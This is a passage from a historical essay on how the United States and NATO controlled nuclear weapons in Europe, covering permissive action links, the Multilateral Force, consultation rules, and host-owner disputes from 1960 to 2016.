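When Kennedy's administration took office in January 1961, it stopped sending additional nuclear weapons to Europe for allied forces. In April, a presidential memorandum listed by the Federation of American Scientists addressed how to secure the weapons in NATO Europe against unauthorised use. In May, Kennedy approved the deployment plan that Eisenhower had signed in his last days in office, but excluded any further weapons for allied forces.

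The halt lasted a little over a year and ended before anyone had fitted a lock. *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962) records how officials explained this to Holifield and his colleagues on 1 May 1962. Until the previous year the United States had sent about 500 warheads to Europe for allied use. It would now send about 1,000 more, bringing the total to nearly 1,600 by July. The deputy secretary of defense, Roswell Gilpatric, conceded that the United States had done things in the wrong order. It had sold its allies aircraft and missiles designed for nuclear warheads and could hardly refuse the warheads now without appearing to act in bad faith. Senator Henry Jackson replied that this was proliferation, not just dispersal.

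Kennedy attached conditions. The locks were to get top priority, starting with the Jupiters. Turkish strike aircraft would get no nuclear weapons for the time being, and no American or allied aircraft on quick reaction alert would carry the more powerful two-stage thermonuclear weapons. Gilpatric admitted that the warheads would go out before the locks were ready. The officials wanted to avoid publicity about the alert aircraft until the locks had made American custody "more effective", which came close to conceding the committee's point.

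Wiesner had meanwhile asked the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built the weapons, to estimate the cost of five programmes. Each programme covered all the weapons in the previous one and added more.

| Weapons to be locked | Total cost | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| Jupiter warheads, and bombs for allied aircraft on alert | $2.9 million | June 1963 |
| All weapons for allied forces, except British systems based in Britain | $8.1 million | October 1963 |
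| The British systems as well | $10.2 million | December 1963 |
| American forces' weapons committed to NATO, except those based in Britain | $15.2 million | March 1964 |
| Those in Britain, and those on American carriers in European waters | $23.4 million | August 1964 |

On 6 June 1962 Kennedy chose the widest programme. National Security Action Memorandum 160 (NSAM 160) committed the government to buy locks for all nuclear weapons "now dispersed and to be dispersed to NATO commands", for both American and allied forces. The cheapest programme would have cost about an eighth as much and dealt with the aircraft that had alarmed Agnew.

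The committee thought that Kennedy had gone too far. Holifield told Lemnitzer that putting locks on weapons aboard American ships, where no foreigner could touch them, might cause delay for no benefit, and Lemnitzer agreed that such cases needed a very careful look. The reasons for the wider order were probably partly diplomatic. Holifield complained that officials kept insisting on uniform treatment of NATO's members, and NSAM 160 told the secretary of defense to consult the State Department about the political problems of assigning some weapons to American forces and others to allies. Putting locks only on the allies' weapons would have shown which troops Washington distrusted. But Wiesner's list also included unauthorised use by American troops, and nothing in the memorandum suggests that Kennedy dismissed this danger.

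### How the lock works

A permissive action link prevents a nuclear weapon from being armed without a code. A pilot who lacks the code can still take off, fly to a city and drop the bomb, but it will not produce a nuclear explosion.

The equipment available in 1962 was crude. Aircraft bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles were to get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number. Some bombs could not easily take this lock, so engineers would put a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug. The arming plugs for those bombs, short-range missiles and nuclear artillery shells would sit in safes that could destroy their contents. Wiesner had no solution for the Davy Crockett, a very small nuclear weapon that might be deployed far forward.

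Later locks were electronic. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, arming the weapon requires two different codes entered at about the same time, in keeping with the two-person rule, and the military changes the codes regularly. Later locks also shut the user out after a limited number of wrong attempts. Without that limit, a thief trying one four-digit code every five seconds could test all 10,000 possibilities in about 14 hours.

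Designers also had to stop people from bypassing the lock. Wiesner wanted it built into the electronics of future weapons, which would make it harder to remove than a device added later. Bellovin (2004), a computer scientist who has collected public information about the locks, quotes one designer's goal that bypassing the lock should be like "performing a tonsillectomy while entering the patient from the wrong end". Some later weapons can also disable themselves if someone tampers with them.

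A coded lock protects the weapon only if the code is kept somewhere else. Wiesner explained that any level of command could hold the code. If a high headquarters held it, nobody at the base could use a bomb until that headquarters sent it. If the American custodian at the base held it, the weapon would be as ready as before, but a mutinous ally would need only to get the code out of him. Wiesner reassured the military that a president could order this second arrangement whenever circumstances demanded. The strength of the American veto therefore depended on where the codes were held, which Washington could change overnight without its allies necessarily knowing.

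### How fast the locks spread

In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the lock programme top priority for resources. The Jupiter missiles, which were supposed to get locks first, left Turkey in April, two months before the date the Atomic Energy Commission had given for finishing their locks. The United States was slower to lock weapons that no ally could reach. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) shows that in August the government postponed a decision on locks for Minuteman, the intercontinental missile based in the American interior, until it had a feasibility report. According to Bartman's *Harold Agnew* (2026), the locks took about two decades to reach every American nuclear weapon.

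Few changes to nuclear control have followed so directly from a visit by legislators. The Joint Committee had a legal right to information, its own technical advisers and a say over funding, since the locks required a supplementary appropriation. Its members had also visited the bases, which State Department officials had not. The Pentagon's custody history concludes that the committee's report may have dealt the "decisive blow" in the military's loss of control over the weapons. It helped that Kennedy wanted tighter control in any case, but Wiesner could recommend a lock in May 1962 because the laboratories had started work on one after Holifield's trip and already had a workable version.

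Without holding a key, the committee discovered that a safeguard existed mostly on paper and made the executive spend money on a real one. It could not have stopped a launch, and it did not ask for that power.

### An owner's lock and a host's refusal

Before the locks, the American veto over a bomb on an alert aircraft depended on a sentry and the ally's good behaviour. An ally willing to break its agreements had the aircraft, the pilot and a complete bomb in one place. This gave it something close to positive control, which was unintended and which the locks removed. Bellovin lists enemies, terrorists and rogue American troops among those the locks are meant to stop, but he says concern about allies was the original motivation.

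The permissive action link, which recent proposals for "PALs for AI" take as a model, was a lock that only the weapons' owner controlled. The host states got no lock of their own, and in 1964 their only veto was still the practical one of grounding their pilots.

The American veto would also be more likely than the host's to hold in the confusion of a war. The United States refuses by withholding the code, so if the president is dead, undecided or out of contact, the bomb stays locked unless someone lower down already has it. A host government that wants to refuse must get an order to its squadron, and the officers there must obey it. If the government is out of contact and its pilots have standing orders to follow SACEUR, they may take off without its consent.

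The two vetoes also cover different weapons. The lock stays on the bomb even if the bomb is loaded onto an American aircraft or stolen. A host's refusal covers only the weapons its own forces would deliver, so Italy's did not cover those carried by the American aircraft at Aviano.

Giving the host a lock as well would not have required a very different device. Once a weapon needed two codes, one could in principle have gone to the Italian or West German government. This is an inference from how the device works, and it ignores the risk that a host's code might not arrive in time. The larger obstacle was political. In 1961 the United States had been reluctant to give Italy even a written promise, and in 1962 it ordered physical controls for the whole of NATO and kept the codes.

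## 1960–1986: Attempts to give the whole alliance a say

Washington's promises to Britain, Italy and Canada covered American weapons based in those countries. A war that began with any of those weapons might also have destroyed Norway or Luxembourg, whose governments had only a general American assurance of consultation when time allowed. In 1954 Lester Pearson, then Canada's foreign minister, suggested the slogan "No annihilation without consultation". The nuclear strategist Klaus Knorr later wrote of "no annihilation without representation". In the early 1960s NATO's fifteen members looked for a way to provide that representation.

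Some governments were wary of the responsibility. According to *No Annihilation Without Representation*, Danish officials worried in the mid-1950s that voters would press the government to say no if they knew Denmark could influence a nuclear decision.

### The Multilateral Force

In June 1962 Thomas Finletter, the American ambassador to NATO, told its council that the United States would join its allies in building a missile fleet. Under this plan, which became the Multilateral Force, the members would own, pay for, man and control the fleet together. The U.S. State Department's *Instructions for the Permanent Representative to the North Atlantic Council (Finletter)* set an initial limit of about 200 missiles and called for at least three nationalities on each ship, so that no nationality would predominate. Putting the missiles at sea would make them harder to hit and avoid political trouble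 over land bases.

A mixed crew is a kind of physical safeguard. It resembles the two-person rule, except that the people watching each other answer to different governments, so no one country could easily take a ship and fire its missiles. But the alliance's members still had to agree on who could order the crew to fire.

The fleet's main purpose was political and concerned West Germany above all. The Americans did not think its missiles were urgently needed for military reasons. Walt Rostow, an adviser to President Kennedy, told him in February 1963 that the Germans wanted "first-class citizenship" in the alliance, and that taking part in a nuclear force was a symbol of it. Kennedy and Harold Macmillan had agreed at Nassau in December 1962 to seek such a force. The next month, Kennedy announced in his *Statement by the President on the Proposed Multilateral NATO Nuclear Force* (1963) that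 the diplomat Livingston Merchant would lead the American side of the negotiations.

Kennedy doubted the project from the start. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from the February meeting records him wondering whether the fleet could attract anyone unless the United States gave up its veto. He saw no reason to do that, and thought it would amount to admitting that European interests differed from American ones. Merchant proposed to insist on unanimity, which he called "the reciprocal relinquishment of the veto by all", although unanimity actually gives every member a veto. It appealed to Washington because the United States could keep its own veto without claiming a special privilege. Merchant's working estimate of the cost was $1.8 billion for eight submarines, or a little more for 25 surface ships.

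The plan would nevertheless have changed the form of American control, because the American veto would have rested on a vote at the top instead of on American custodians beside each weapon. Kennedy learned that month that this required new legislation on the custody of warheads. John McNaughton, a Defense Department official, explained that the fleet would be easier to sell if the United States exercised its control "at the summit", as the other members would, and not "all the way along the line" through custody of the warheads. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*, Kennedy was reluctant but seemed to be persuaded, partly because Congress might accept the change if the unanimity rule stayed.

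The French and the Germans had opposite objections. The French called the project the "multilateral farce", and Time's *NATO Nagging* explained that they thought sharing was an illusion as long as the United States kept control. Kustnetsov's *The Multilateral Force debates* describes German concern that other European countries could veto the use of nuclear weapons on German territory. Chancellor Adenauer still accepted the American terms in April 1963, but his government did not expect them to last. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Germany and MLF*, his defence minister, Kai-Uwe von Hassel, talked openly of persuading the Americans to give up any special veto once the fleet existed. West Germany was to pay 40% of the costs.

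Removing the American veto would have met the French objection, and removing the other Europeans' vetoes would have met the German one. But if nobody had a veto, a majority could use nuclear weapons on German soil against Germany's wishes. American officials postponed the choice. According to Time's *NATO Facts Without Flowers*, George Ball, the under secretary of state, said in a speech that the United States would keep its veto at first and that an executive body would eventually control the fleet.

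Kennedy also said, as quoted in Papers Past's *Nuclear Arms in Europe*, that the weapons might have to be fired within five minutes, and that somebody would have to make that judgement for Europe. If the American president did not, the French president, the British prime minister "or someone else" would have to.

### Proposed voting rules

Dirk Stikker, NATO's secretary general, had tried to work out who should authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Stikker (1961), in *The Question of the Political Authorities*, divided possible wars into clear-cut and doubtful cases. An all-out Soviet nuclear attack would leave no time to consult anyone, so he wanted the council to give NATO's commanders standing authorisation to respond with all the force available to them. He thought the same might work for an all-out conventional attack, if the allies could define one.

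The doubtful cases were local clashes that escalated, or a limited Soviet attack meant to test NATO's resolve. In these cases governments would have a little time, and Stikker wanted them to use it. But he did not think NATO could keep its usual rule of unanimity, because it would let a small minority stop the others from acting. He also opposed leaving the decision to three governments. He expected others to protest and ask to make it four or five, and he did not see how countries could accept having no say in a decision that might wipe out their populations.

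Stikker himself suggested weighted voting. Four powers, not always the same four, would have enough votes to decide if they agreed. If they did not, one or two of the major members could form a majority with several smaller ones. Stikker gave no figures, but in an invented example, the United States, Britain, France, West Germany and Italy might have four votes each and the other ten members one each, for a total of 30, with 16 needed to act. Any four of the larger countries could then authorise nuclear use, as could two of them with eight of the smaller ones. The four European powers could also outvote the United States on the use of American weapons.

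The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from Stikker's February 1962 meeting with Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, records that Stikker had listed weighted voting and a smaller group so that the council would consider every option, but expected agreement on neither. Rusk said the United States would consider sympathetically any alternative on which the allies could agree. The offer carried little risk because the allies could not agree on one. The United States itself found both of Stikker's options unacceptable.

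In February 1963, Knorr proposed a NATO missile force that all fifteen members would run by consensus in peacetime. In war, five members would take over and decide by majority, so three countries without nuclear weapons could have outvoted the United States and Britain. *No Annihilation Without Representation* calls such a system "scarcely credible".

General Norstad made another proposal shortly after retiring as SACEUR. President de Gaulle had proposed in 1958 that the United States, Britain and France direct the alliance. Norstad suggested adding West Germany and perhaps two other members in rotation, and having the group decide by majority. A member that dissented could withhold its own nuclear forces, except those it had already committed to NATO.

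This was the most practical of the proposals, because it let an outvoted nuclear power stay out of part of the war. The United States could have withheld its home-based bombers and missiles, although the Soviet Union might not have cared which American weapons had Washington's approval. West Germany had no nuclear forces of its own to withhold, so its real means of dissent would still have been to ground its pilots.

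Once the American weapons in Europe had coded locks, a majority that outvoted Washington in any of these votes would still have needed Washington's codes to use them. For a voting rule to be binding, the United States would therefore have had to give up some of its physical control beforehand.

### What the arithmetic favours

The rules differ in how many key-holders must consent, and the effect of that number on a force can be estimated. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder has a 95% chance of being reachable in time and, when use would be wrong, a 1% chance of consenting by mistake. Assume that these chances are independent and that a reachable holder always consents when use is justified.

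With two keys, both holders are reachable about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95), and both make the mistake 0.01% of the time (0.01 × 0.01). With fifteen keys that must all turn, every holder is reachable only about 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵), so the alliance would fail to act more than half the time even if every government wanted to.

Under a 3-of-5 rule like Knorr's, two holders can be missing. The chance of reaching at least three is

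0.95⁵ + 5 × 0.95⁴ × 0.05 + 10 × 0.95³ × 0.05² ≈ 99.9%.

Wrongful use requires mistakes by three of the five holders. There are ten possible groups of three, so the probability is about 10 × 0.01³, or 0.001%.

| Rule | Available when needed | Wrongful use | Refusals needed to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key | 95% | 1% | 1 |
| Two keys, both needed | 90% | 0.01% | 1 |
| Any three of five | 99.9% | 0.001% | 3 |
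| All fifteen | 46% | practically zero | 1 |

On these numbers, a 3-of-5 rule appears to avoid the always/never dilemma, because it is more available than a single key and ten times safer than two keys.

The safety figure depends on the holders making their mistakes independently, which NATO's governments would not have done, because they would all have been reading the same request from the same commander. A participant in the Fallex 68 exercise noticed the effort that went into getting staff officers to describe the military situation as desperate enough to win approval. Suppose that half of each holder's 1% error rate comes from a shared source, such as a misleading report that convinces everyone. All the holders are then wrong together 0.5% of the time, and adding keys cannot bring wrongful use below that. This is 50 times the table's figure for two keys and 500 times its figure for 3-of-5.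 Absences can also have a common cause, since one attack on a communications centre could cut off several governments.

The other drawback of a 3-of-5 rule is that no single state has a veto. Blocking a k-of-n rule takes n − k + 1 refusals, so each holder has a veto only if k equals n. The 3-of-5 rule has high availability because it can work without two of its members, whether they are out of contact or opposed. If each reachable government agreed only nine times in ten, availability would fall to about 10% under fifteen-way unanimity and about 73% with two keys, but would still be about 98% under 3-of-5. This helps a commander, but it defeats the purpose for a government that wanted a key in order to stay out of somebody else's war. Ten of NATO's fifteen members would not have had a key at all.

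### The Athens Guidelines and the Nuclear Planning Group

In May 1962, before the argument over the fleet had begun in earnest, NATO's ministers met in Athens and settled for a promise to consult. The Athens Guidelines distinguished three cases, much as Stikker had. If the Soviet Union attacked with nuclear weapons, the possibilities for consultation would be "extremely limited". If it launched a large conventional attack, the allies "anticipated" consultation. If conventional forces could not hold a smaller or more ambiguous attack, the decision to use nuclear weapons would be "subject to prior consultation" in the council.

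The commitment to consult was firmest where the allies would have the most time, but even there the nuclear powers had only to hear objections, not obey them. Days later a British MP asked whether consultation "as far as it is possible" was the same as a joint decision. The defence minister replied that joint decision applied to the special agreement between Britain and the United States (Hansard, 1962). The promise Britain had received from the United States was thus stronger than the one given to the alliance as a whole.

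The guidelines also left out the procedure for authorising nuclear use. An American analysis of July 1962 described the decision-making process as "obscure" and the source of SACEUR's authorisation as "unspecified NATO authorities". Four years later General Lemnitzer, by then SACEUR, was asked during an exercise what he did with requests to use nuclear weapons. He said he put them on the secretary general's desk, and the secretary general handled them after that.

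By the mid-1960s the allies had given up on the Multilateral Force. Denis Healey, the British defence secretary, had told the Americans in talks on a joint force that the real aim was a control system that would satisfy the non-nuclear allies and familiarise them with the problems of strategic weapons (National Security Archive records). In May 1965 Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, proposed a committee of defence ministers, which could teach the allies about these problems without shared hardware. His proposal led to the Nuclear Planning Group, which first met in Washington in April 1967. NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group* (2017) lists seven countries at that meeting: the United States, Britain, West Germany, Italy, Canada, the Netherlands and Turkey. Membership rotated at first.

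The group discussed policy in peacetime and was not meant to decide whether to use nuclear weapons in war. The United States had meanwhile ruled out anything like the fleet. National Security Archive documents show that, while negotiating a nuclear nonproliferation treaty with the Soviet Union, it told the NATO council that it would not transfer nuclear weapons to non-nuclear countries or give up control of its own.

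### "Special weight" and the German agreements

In 1967 NATO adopted a strategy of flexible response, under which it might begin with a few nuclear strikes rather than an all-out attack. The strikes would fall on NATO territory, on the Soviet Union's allies or at sea. This made the choice of targets urgent for West Germany, where much of the fighting would happen.

Norway had raised the same problem in 1960, when it asked that no allied nuclear weapon strike its territory or waters without its government's approval. Norstad replied that commanders would obtain approval "to the maximum practicable extent", which was not a guarantee. In April 1967 West Germany asked for host countries to have a "special influence" on decisions. A year later the allies agreed to give "special weight" to the views of three sets of countries:

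- those on or from whose territory the weapons would be used
- those providing the warheads
- those providing or manning the aircraft or missiles that would deliver them

If a Belgian aircraft took off from Belgium with an American bomb for a target in West Germany, all three governments' views would have special weight. The formula had no rule for settling disagreements among them. Since the United States provided nearly all the warheads, its views would almost always have special weight, and it alone could release the weapons.

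West Germany sought firmer commitments through separate agreements with each nuclear power. In 1967 it asked Washington for immediate notice whenever SACEUR requested selective use of nuclear weapons from or on German soil, and for joint consultations before any release. It also wanted to confirm any selective use by German forces under SACEUR's orders. This last request was the most concrete because it would have made German confirmation a required step. Germany's existing veto was only a practical one, which depended on German officers calling home before they obeyed an American general. The two governments reached a consultation agreement under President Johnson, and the Germans then sought further reassurance from President Nixon.

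Under the British agreement of 1971, the prime minister had to "consult directly with" the West German chancellor before releasing British nuclear weapons stored in West Germany, even if there was no chance to consult the rest of NATO. The prime minister did not need the chancellor's consent.

France was the hardest case. In 1974 it deployed Pluton, a nuclear missile whose short range meant that its likely targets were in West Germany. The missiles stood on French soil with French crews, and France had left NATO's integrated command, so West Germany had no base, aircraft or pilot to withhold. The West German government spent more than a decade asking for a consultation agreement. In February 1986 President Mitterrand promised to consult it about using these weapons against targets in West Germany, but the two governments had not worked out how to do this when the Cold War ended.

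### The dispute over formal procedures

In the summer of 1968 NATO's secretary general, Manlio Brosio, had his staff send the member governments a questionnaire on who could start consultation, who would make the final decision and how the allies' views would reach the nuclear powers. The United States deliberately did not answer, but all the other allies substantially agreed on several principles.

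In February 1969, Melvin Laird, the American defense secretary, told Brosio that detailed procedures could paralyse the decision-maker, and that if the Soviet Union noticed, it might doubt NATO's ability to respond and be tempted to test it. Canadian and British representatives had suggested letting the council veto nuclear use after an American president had released the weapons. American officials objected that a breakdown in communications would then leave NATO unable to act.

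Brosio replied that every country, and especially the smallest, had to have "a plausible way fixed ahead of time" to be heard in a crisis. The other allies agreed on modest principles. The secretary general would pass their views to the nuclear power, which would still decide, and unanimity was not the aim.

Laird had a good argument against a council veto, as the 46% figure suggests, but it works less well against a procedure for passing on opinions. Such a procedure could have had a deadline, after which the president was free to act whether or not anyone had replied. The Soviet Union would have had little reason to see that as paralyzing.

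American officials wanted more freedom to act without consulting allies than the need for speed can explain. They noted internally that they would have no obligation to consult NATO even about a formal request from SACEUR "unless and until the US tentatively decided to grant the request". The allies would then have been commenting on a decision already partly made. In May 1974 Donald Rumsfeld, then ambassador to NATO, told the allies that "the development of a collective view" was not the objective of consultation.

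The Americans largely prevailed, and NATO kept its procedures vague. The vagueness spared the allies a public quarrel about who could overrule whom, but according to *No Annihilation Without Representation*, it also made a chaotic decision in wartime more likely.

### What the exercises showed

*Basics of a New Nuclear Strategy* (Kamp, 2025) recommends the Cold War consultation rules as a basis for NATO's nuclear debate today. The alliance's exercises came closest to testing those rules, but the test was imperfect because officials and officers mostly stood in for the politicians.

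In WINTEX-75 the commanders sent warnings and requests to NATO's defence committee. The members discussed them, and the secretary general forwarded their views to the nuclear powers. In London a mock cabinet read the messages and instructed its ambassador. The steps followed the right order, but American officials worried about how long the messages took to reach the committee and the capitals. To gain time, commanders were to send a "Whiskey" message warning that a request might follow, then a "Romeo" message making the request.

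Slow messages greatly weaken a rule that requires many governments to reply. If delays cut each government's chance of replying in time from 95% to 80%, a rule requiring all fifteen to agree would work less than 4% of the time, a two-key rule 64% of the time, and a 3-of-5 rule about 94% of the time.

Two years later an American assessment of WINTEX-77 found that the players tended "to skip over the complicated procedures and weighty decisions" involved in getting 15 countries to go to war together. In Able Archer 83, in November 1983, NATO's forces practised the move from conventional to nuclear war without any of the alliance's political authorities, to check that they could carry out a nuclear order once they had one. NATO thus rehearsed positive control more thoroughly than the consultation that was supposed to come before it.

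The Soviet Union was watching for that consultation. In February 1983 the KGB sent some of its station chiefs a mostly accurate account of how NATO's nuclear consultations would work and told them to look for signs of preparation for an attack. The more governments NATO consulted, the more chances Soviet intelligence would have had to learn that the alliance was considering nuclear use, possibly before the US president had made a decision.

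## 1974–2016: Disputes that tested trust between hosts and the United States

In July 1974, Greece and Turkey, both NATO members, came close to war with each other. NATO had designed its consultations for a war with the Soviet Union. Both countries had American nuclear weapons on their soil and forces assigned to deliver them. On 15 July the military junta in Athens engineered a coup in Cyprus, which had a Greek majority and a Turkish minority, and on 20 July Turkey landed troops on the island.

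According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *The Cyprus Crisis and Discord along NATO's Southern Flank*, the head of the CIA warned just before Turkey's landing on Cyprus that Turkey might also strike Greek airfields. If nuclear-armed aircraft were on alert there, such a strike would have meant one ally bombing American nuclear weapons on another's runways.

### Greece and Turkey in 1974

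When the Turkish troops landed, the American defense secretary, James Schlesinger, gave his European commanders an order about aircraft in Greece and Turkey and surface-to-air missiles in Greece. Censors have blacked out what he wanted done, but the remaining text refers to doing something "from" the missiles, so he probably told the commanders to remove the nuclear weapons from the aircraft and missiles. Documents from the National Security Archive support this reading. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, told the British foreign secretary that the nuclear weapons in both countries "had been secured".

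The custody history by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy) quotes a memorandum of September 1975 that may also concern Greece, although the country's name is redacted. Crews there had removed nuclear warheads from air defence missiles during an event that is also redacted, and the warheads were still in storage under American guard. If the country was Greece, the warheads came off the missiles in 1974 but stayed in the country for at least another year.

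None of these records shows what part the coded locks played, and some weapons may not have had them. In July 1976, 14 years after President Kennedy ordered locks for all the weapons in NATO Europe, President Ford was still making locks a condition of deployment there, possibly with an exception that censors have removed. But even a locked bomb could have been hit in an air raid or captured. Moving it from the aircraft to storage kept it away from the pilot and probably made it less likely to be a target.

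The United States could do this with its own custodians, although it still needed some cooperation from the hosts. Schlesinger soon heard that the Turks were not cooperating fully with American "efforts", which may have included the unloading. The Greeks seized an American merchant ship towing ten barges of munitions, three of them bound for Turkey, and unloaded the cargo in Greece. This showed that the junta was willing to take at least conventional American weapons by force.

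The Greek government changed during the crisis. The junta's botched mobilisation put disloyal officers in command of combat units. On 22 July army officers called for the return of Constantine Karamanlis, a former prime minister living in Paris, and he took office two days later. In August he withdrew Greek forces from NATO's command, and so from SACEUR, who would have given them their nuclear orders. He kept Greece's seat in the Nuclear Planning Group, which preserved its voice in nuclear policy.

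Two further episodes remain partly secret. On 21 July Schlesinger and Kissinger debated a proposal that Schlesinger expected the Soviet Union to regard as "quite a plum". The proposal may have been to withdraw nuclear weapons, but other withdrawals would also have pleased the Soviet Union. That afternoon the United States gave Greece and Turkey 12 hours to accept a ceasefire and threatened a consequence that censors have blacked out. Both accepted. If the threat was to remove the nuclear weapons, it would be a rare case of an owner threatening removal to put pressure on its hosts.

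### A small guard in Turkey

Congress punished Turkey for its invasion of Cyprus by cutting off military sales and aid in February 1975. When the House of Representatives refused in July to ease the embargo, Turkey suspended American operations at four intelligence sites and a radio navigation station. It left Incirlik, an air base in southern Turkey, open for NATO purposes only.

On 9 August Schlesinger told President Ford how exposed the nuclear weapons were. According to the partly censored White House memorandum of the meeting, the American guard was small and the host was responsible for general security. General George Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that "a couple of Turks wandered into these areas" during the takeover of the other facilities. The American in charge of a site might be only a captain or a major, and if he could not reach anyone he was free to start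 shooting.

Brown wanted to restrict this freedom to obvious raids, because an isolated captain might otherwise start a battle with an ally over two lost soldiers. But if the captain waited to be sure, he might lose the weapons. This is the always/never dilemma again, applied to a guard's decision to shoot. Brown worried most about the isolated bases, since the commander of a busy base could get help.

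Schlesinger had drafted new orders that would not require forcible resistance in some contingencies. In one, the Americans would tell the Turkish government that there must have been a mistake and "get them out". The National Security Archive takes "them" to mean the weapons, though it could also mean Turkish soldiers. Schlesinger thought that leaving something, presumably the weapons, in local hands would be worse than an alternative that censors have deleted. The deleted alternative was likely destruction, since Brown mentioned that the two countries had joint instructions for it. Ford asked for at least 24 hours to think it over.

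Turkey made no move against the weapons. It had better leverage in the intelligence sites, which monitored Soviet missile tests. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, closing them cut off more than 80% of the information the United States had been getting from Turkey, and about 15% of everything it learned about Soviet missile testing. A Pentagon official judged that the United States could replace only part of this source, and that doing so would take much time and money. Congress eased the embargo in October 1975 without having won any concessions, but Turkey kept the sites closed.

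A host can thus put pressure on an owner without touching the weapons. Turkey had no code and no legal right to the bombs, but it controlled facilities that the United States needed and could not easily replace. It could also apply this pressure gradually, whereas seizing a bomb would have been extreme and hard to reverse.

### Britain's second key in 1983

Nobody expected a coup or a seizure in Britain, but many voters and members of Parliament distrusted the United States, which planned to base 160 ground-launched cruise missiles there. According to Hansard (1983), a minister told the Commons in April 1983 that the government had considered and rejected a dual key when NATO agreed on the missiles in December 1979.

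Supporters of a second key thought it would be simple to provide. One MP pointed out in a debate (Hansard, 1983) that American launch procedures already needed two people, and said it would be relatively easy to give the two roles to different nationalities. He added that American and European officers already shared control of the short-range Lance missile. Lord Kennet outlined a fuller design when he asked (Hansard, 1983) what it would cost to have a small British force without whose participation a launch would be "physically impossible", whether the missiles were on or off their bases.

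Margaret Thatcher and a few senior ministers discussed whether to ask for a dual key on 28 March. The minutes, in the UK Cabinet's *Nuclear Defence Policy* (1983), show that they doubted whether anything less would fully satisfy the critics. They called the two keys on the old Thor missiles an "unhelpful" precedent. But they saw urgent reasons not to ask for a key at that stage, and there was no time to negotiate one before a Commons debate expected soon after Easter. They also thought that the United States had shown trust in Britain when it agreed to supply Polaris and Trident missiles, and that Britain should show the same trust in return.

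*Concern About Future U.S. Reliability Influenced British Quest for Trident Missiles* (Burr, 2021) shows that ministers were afraid of seeming to distrust the Americans partly because they feared being left undefended. They wanted to be sure that the United States would defend its allies, and a second key could not guarantee that.

American diplomats feared that including even the words "joint decision" in an updated version of the 1958 agreement would lead Italy and other hosts to ask for similar wording. Italy had already obtained wording like Britain's in 1962.

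The refusal was firmer in public than in private. A week after a minister told Parliament that the question of a dual key did not arise, Thatcher's group instructed British negotiators not to exclude one, in case domestic pressure forced ministers to ask for it. Meanwhile, the group wanted President Reagan to state publicly that no president would use the weapons in Britain without the prime minister's consent. In May Reagan came close, calling the understanding "a sort of veto power". A British defence paper in July was more explicit, and officials quoted by Papers Past said the government had never before published the arrangement so clearly.

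Reagan's words did not satisfy David Owen, a former foreign secretary, who in July pressed Thatcher to involve RAF personnel in a dual-key mechanism (Hansard, 1983). He thought that technical delays elsewhere might leave Britain as the only ally deploying cruise missiles that year. In October American forces invaded Grenada, a Commonwealth country, after Reagan's government had concealed its intentions from the British. Anglea argues that this deception broke the trust on which the nuclear relationship depended. The invasion showed that Washington could hide a military operation from a close ally, though it did not directly test the nuclear promise, which covered weapons based in Britain. The first missiles still arrived in November.

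### The informal veto

Cruise missiles travelled on lorries and were easy targets at a known base, so in a crisis the launchers were supposed to drive out and hide in the countryside. They would use British roads and travel with RAF personnel. Britain could therefore delay or obstruct them by withholding local cooperation, which gave it an informal veto.

The Americans wanted SACEUR to be able to disperse the missiles without political approval if the missiles' survival required it. British ministers agreed because aircraft carrying nuclear weapons could already take off in an emergency to avoid destruction. They chose to treat this as a use of the British veto, and the agreement would make clear that the prime minister had exercised her right of decision by approving emergency dispersal in advance. Dispersal in any other circumstances would need a joint decision. The advance approval applied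 only to moving the missiles and did not change how the decision to fire them would be made.

Michael Heseltine, the defence secretary, also proposed a precaution that the Americans would not know about. The RAF officer in charge of the accompanying personnel and the Ministry of Defence police at the bases would report at once if anyone ordered the missiles out. The government would then learn of the order very early and could "take steps to have the order changed". The minutes record no separate decision on the proposal.

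A second key was difficult mainly because it required American consent, new hardware and a public admission of distrust. Heseltine's plan would have required none of these, but it would also have achieved much less. An early warning would have given the prime minister time to telephone Washington, but it could not have stopped a launch. British escorts could have refused to accompany the launchers, and police could perhaps have blocked a road, but only if the Americans needed to leave the base, and nothing in the British arrangements physically prevented them from firing inside it. The informal veto was strongest in a slow crisis, when the Americans would want the launchers dispersed and safe, and weakest in a sudden attack.

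### Incirlik in 2016

On the night of 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. The United States stored nuclear bombs at Incirlik Air Base, about 50 according to a 2019 National Security Archive figure. Tanker aircraft from the base refuelled F-16s flown by the plotters, and when the coup failed the government arrested the base's Turkish commander. The authorities also temporarily closed the airspace and cut off mains power, which left the Americans running the base on generators for about a week. There is no public evidence that anyone tried to reach the bombs.

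Observers nevertheless argued over how safe the bombs had been. Those who thought they were safe pointed to several barriers. The bombs were in underground vaults, whereas in 1960 they had been under the wings of waiting aircraft. American troops guarded them, and nobody could set off a nuclear explosion without getting past the coded locks. The coup also collapsed overnight, so even if the plotters had captured a bomb, they would have had little time to work on it.

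Others countered that a bomb could be dangerous without exploding as designed. Rebels could have held it hostage, or threatened to blow it up and scatter its plutonium. The American guards also depended on Turkey for the outer perimeter, power and use of the runway, and the Turkish officer in charge was now accused of siding with the plotters. Members of Congress had feared a divided host like this since their visits in 1960. After the Turkish coup that year, their staff claimed that General Norstad had twice almost ordered the weapons out. Norstad denied it and said that officers had only routinely reviewed the evacuation plans.

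The reassuring view about a nuclear explosion seems right for a coup that lasted one night. It is weaker if the threat is the host government, which would have far longer to defeat a lock. The Turkish government cut the power in 2016 while it was putting down the rebellion, and nothing suggests that it wanted the bombs, but the cut showed how much of the base it could shut down. The strength of the American guard, the vaults' need for outside power and the evacuation plans all remain secret, so outsiders cannot say how long the bombs would have stayed secure against a determined government.

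### Getting the weapons out

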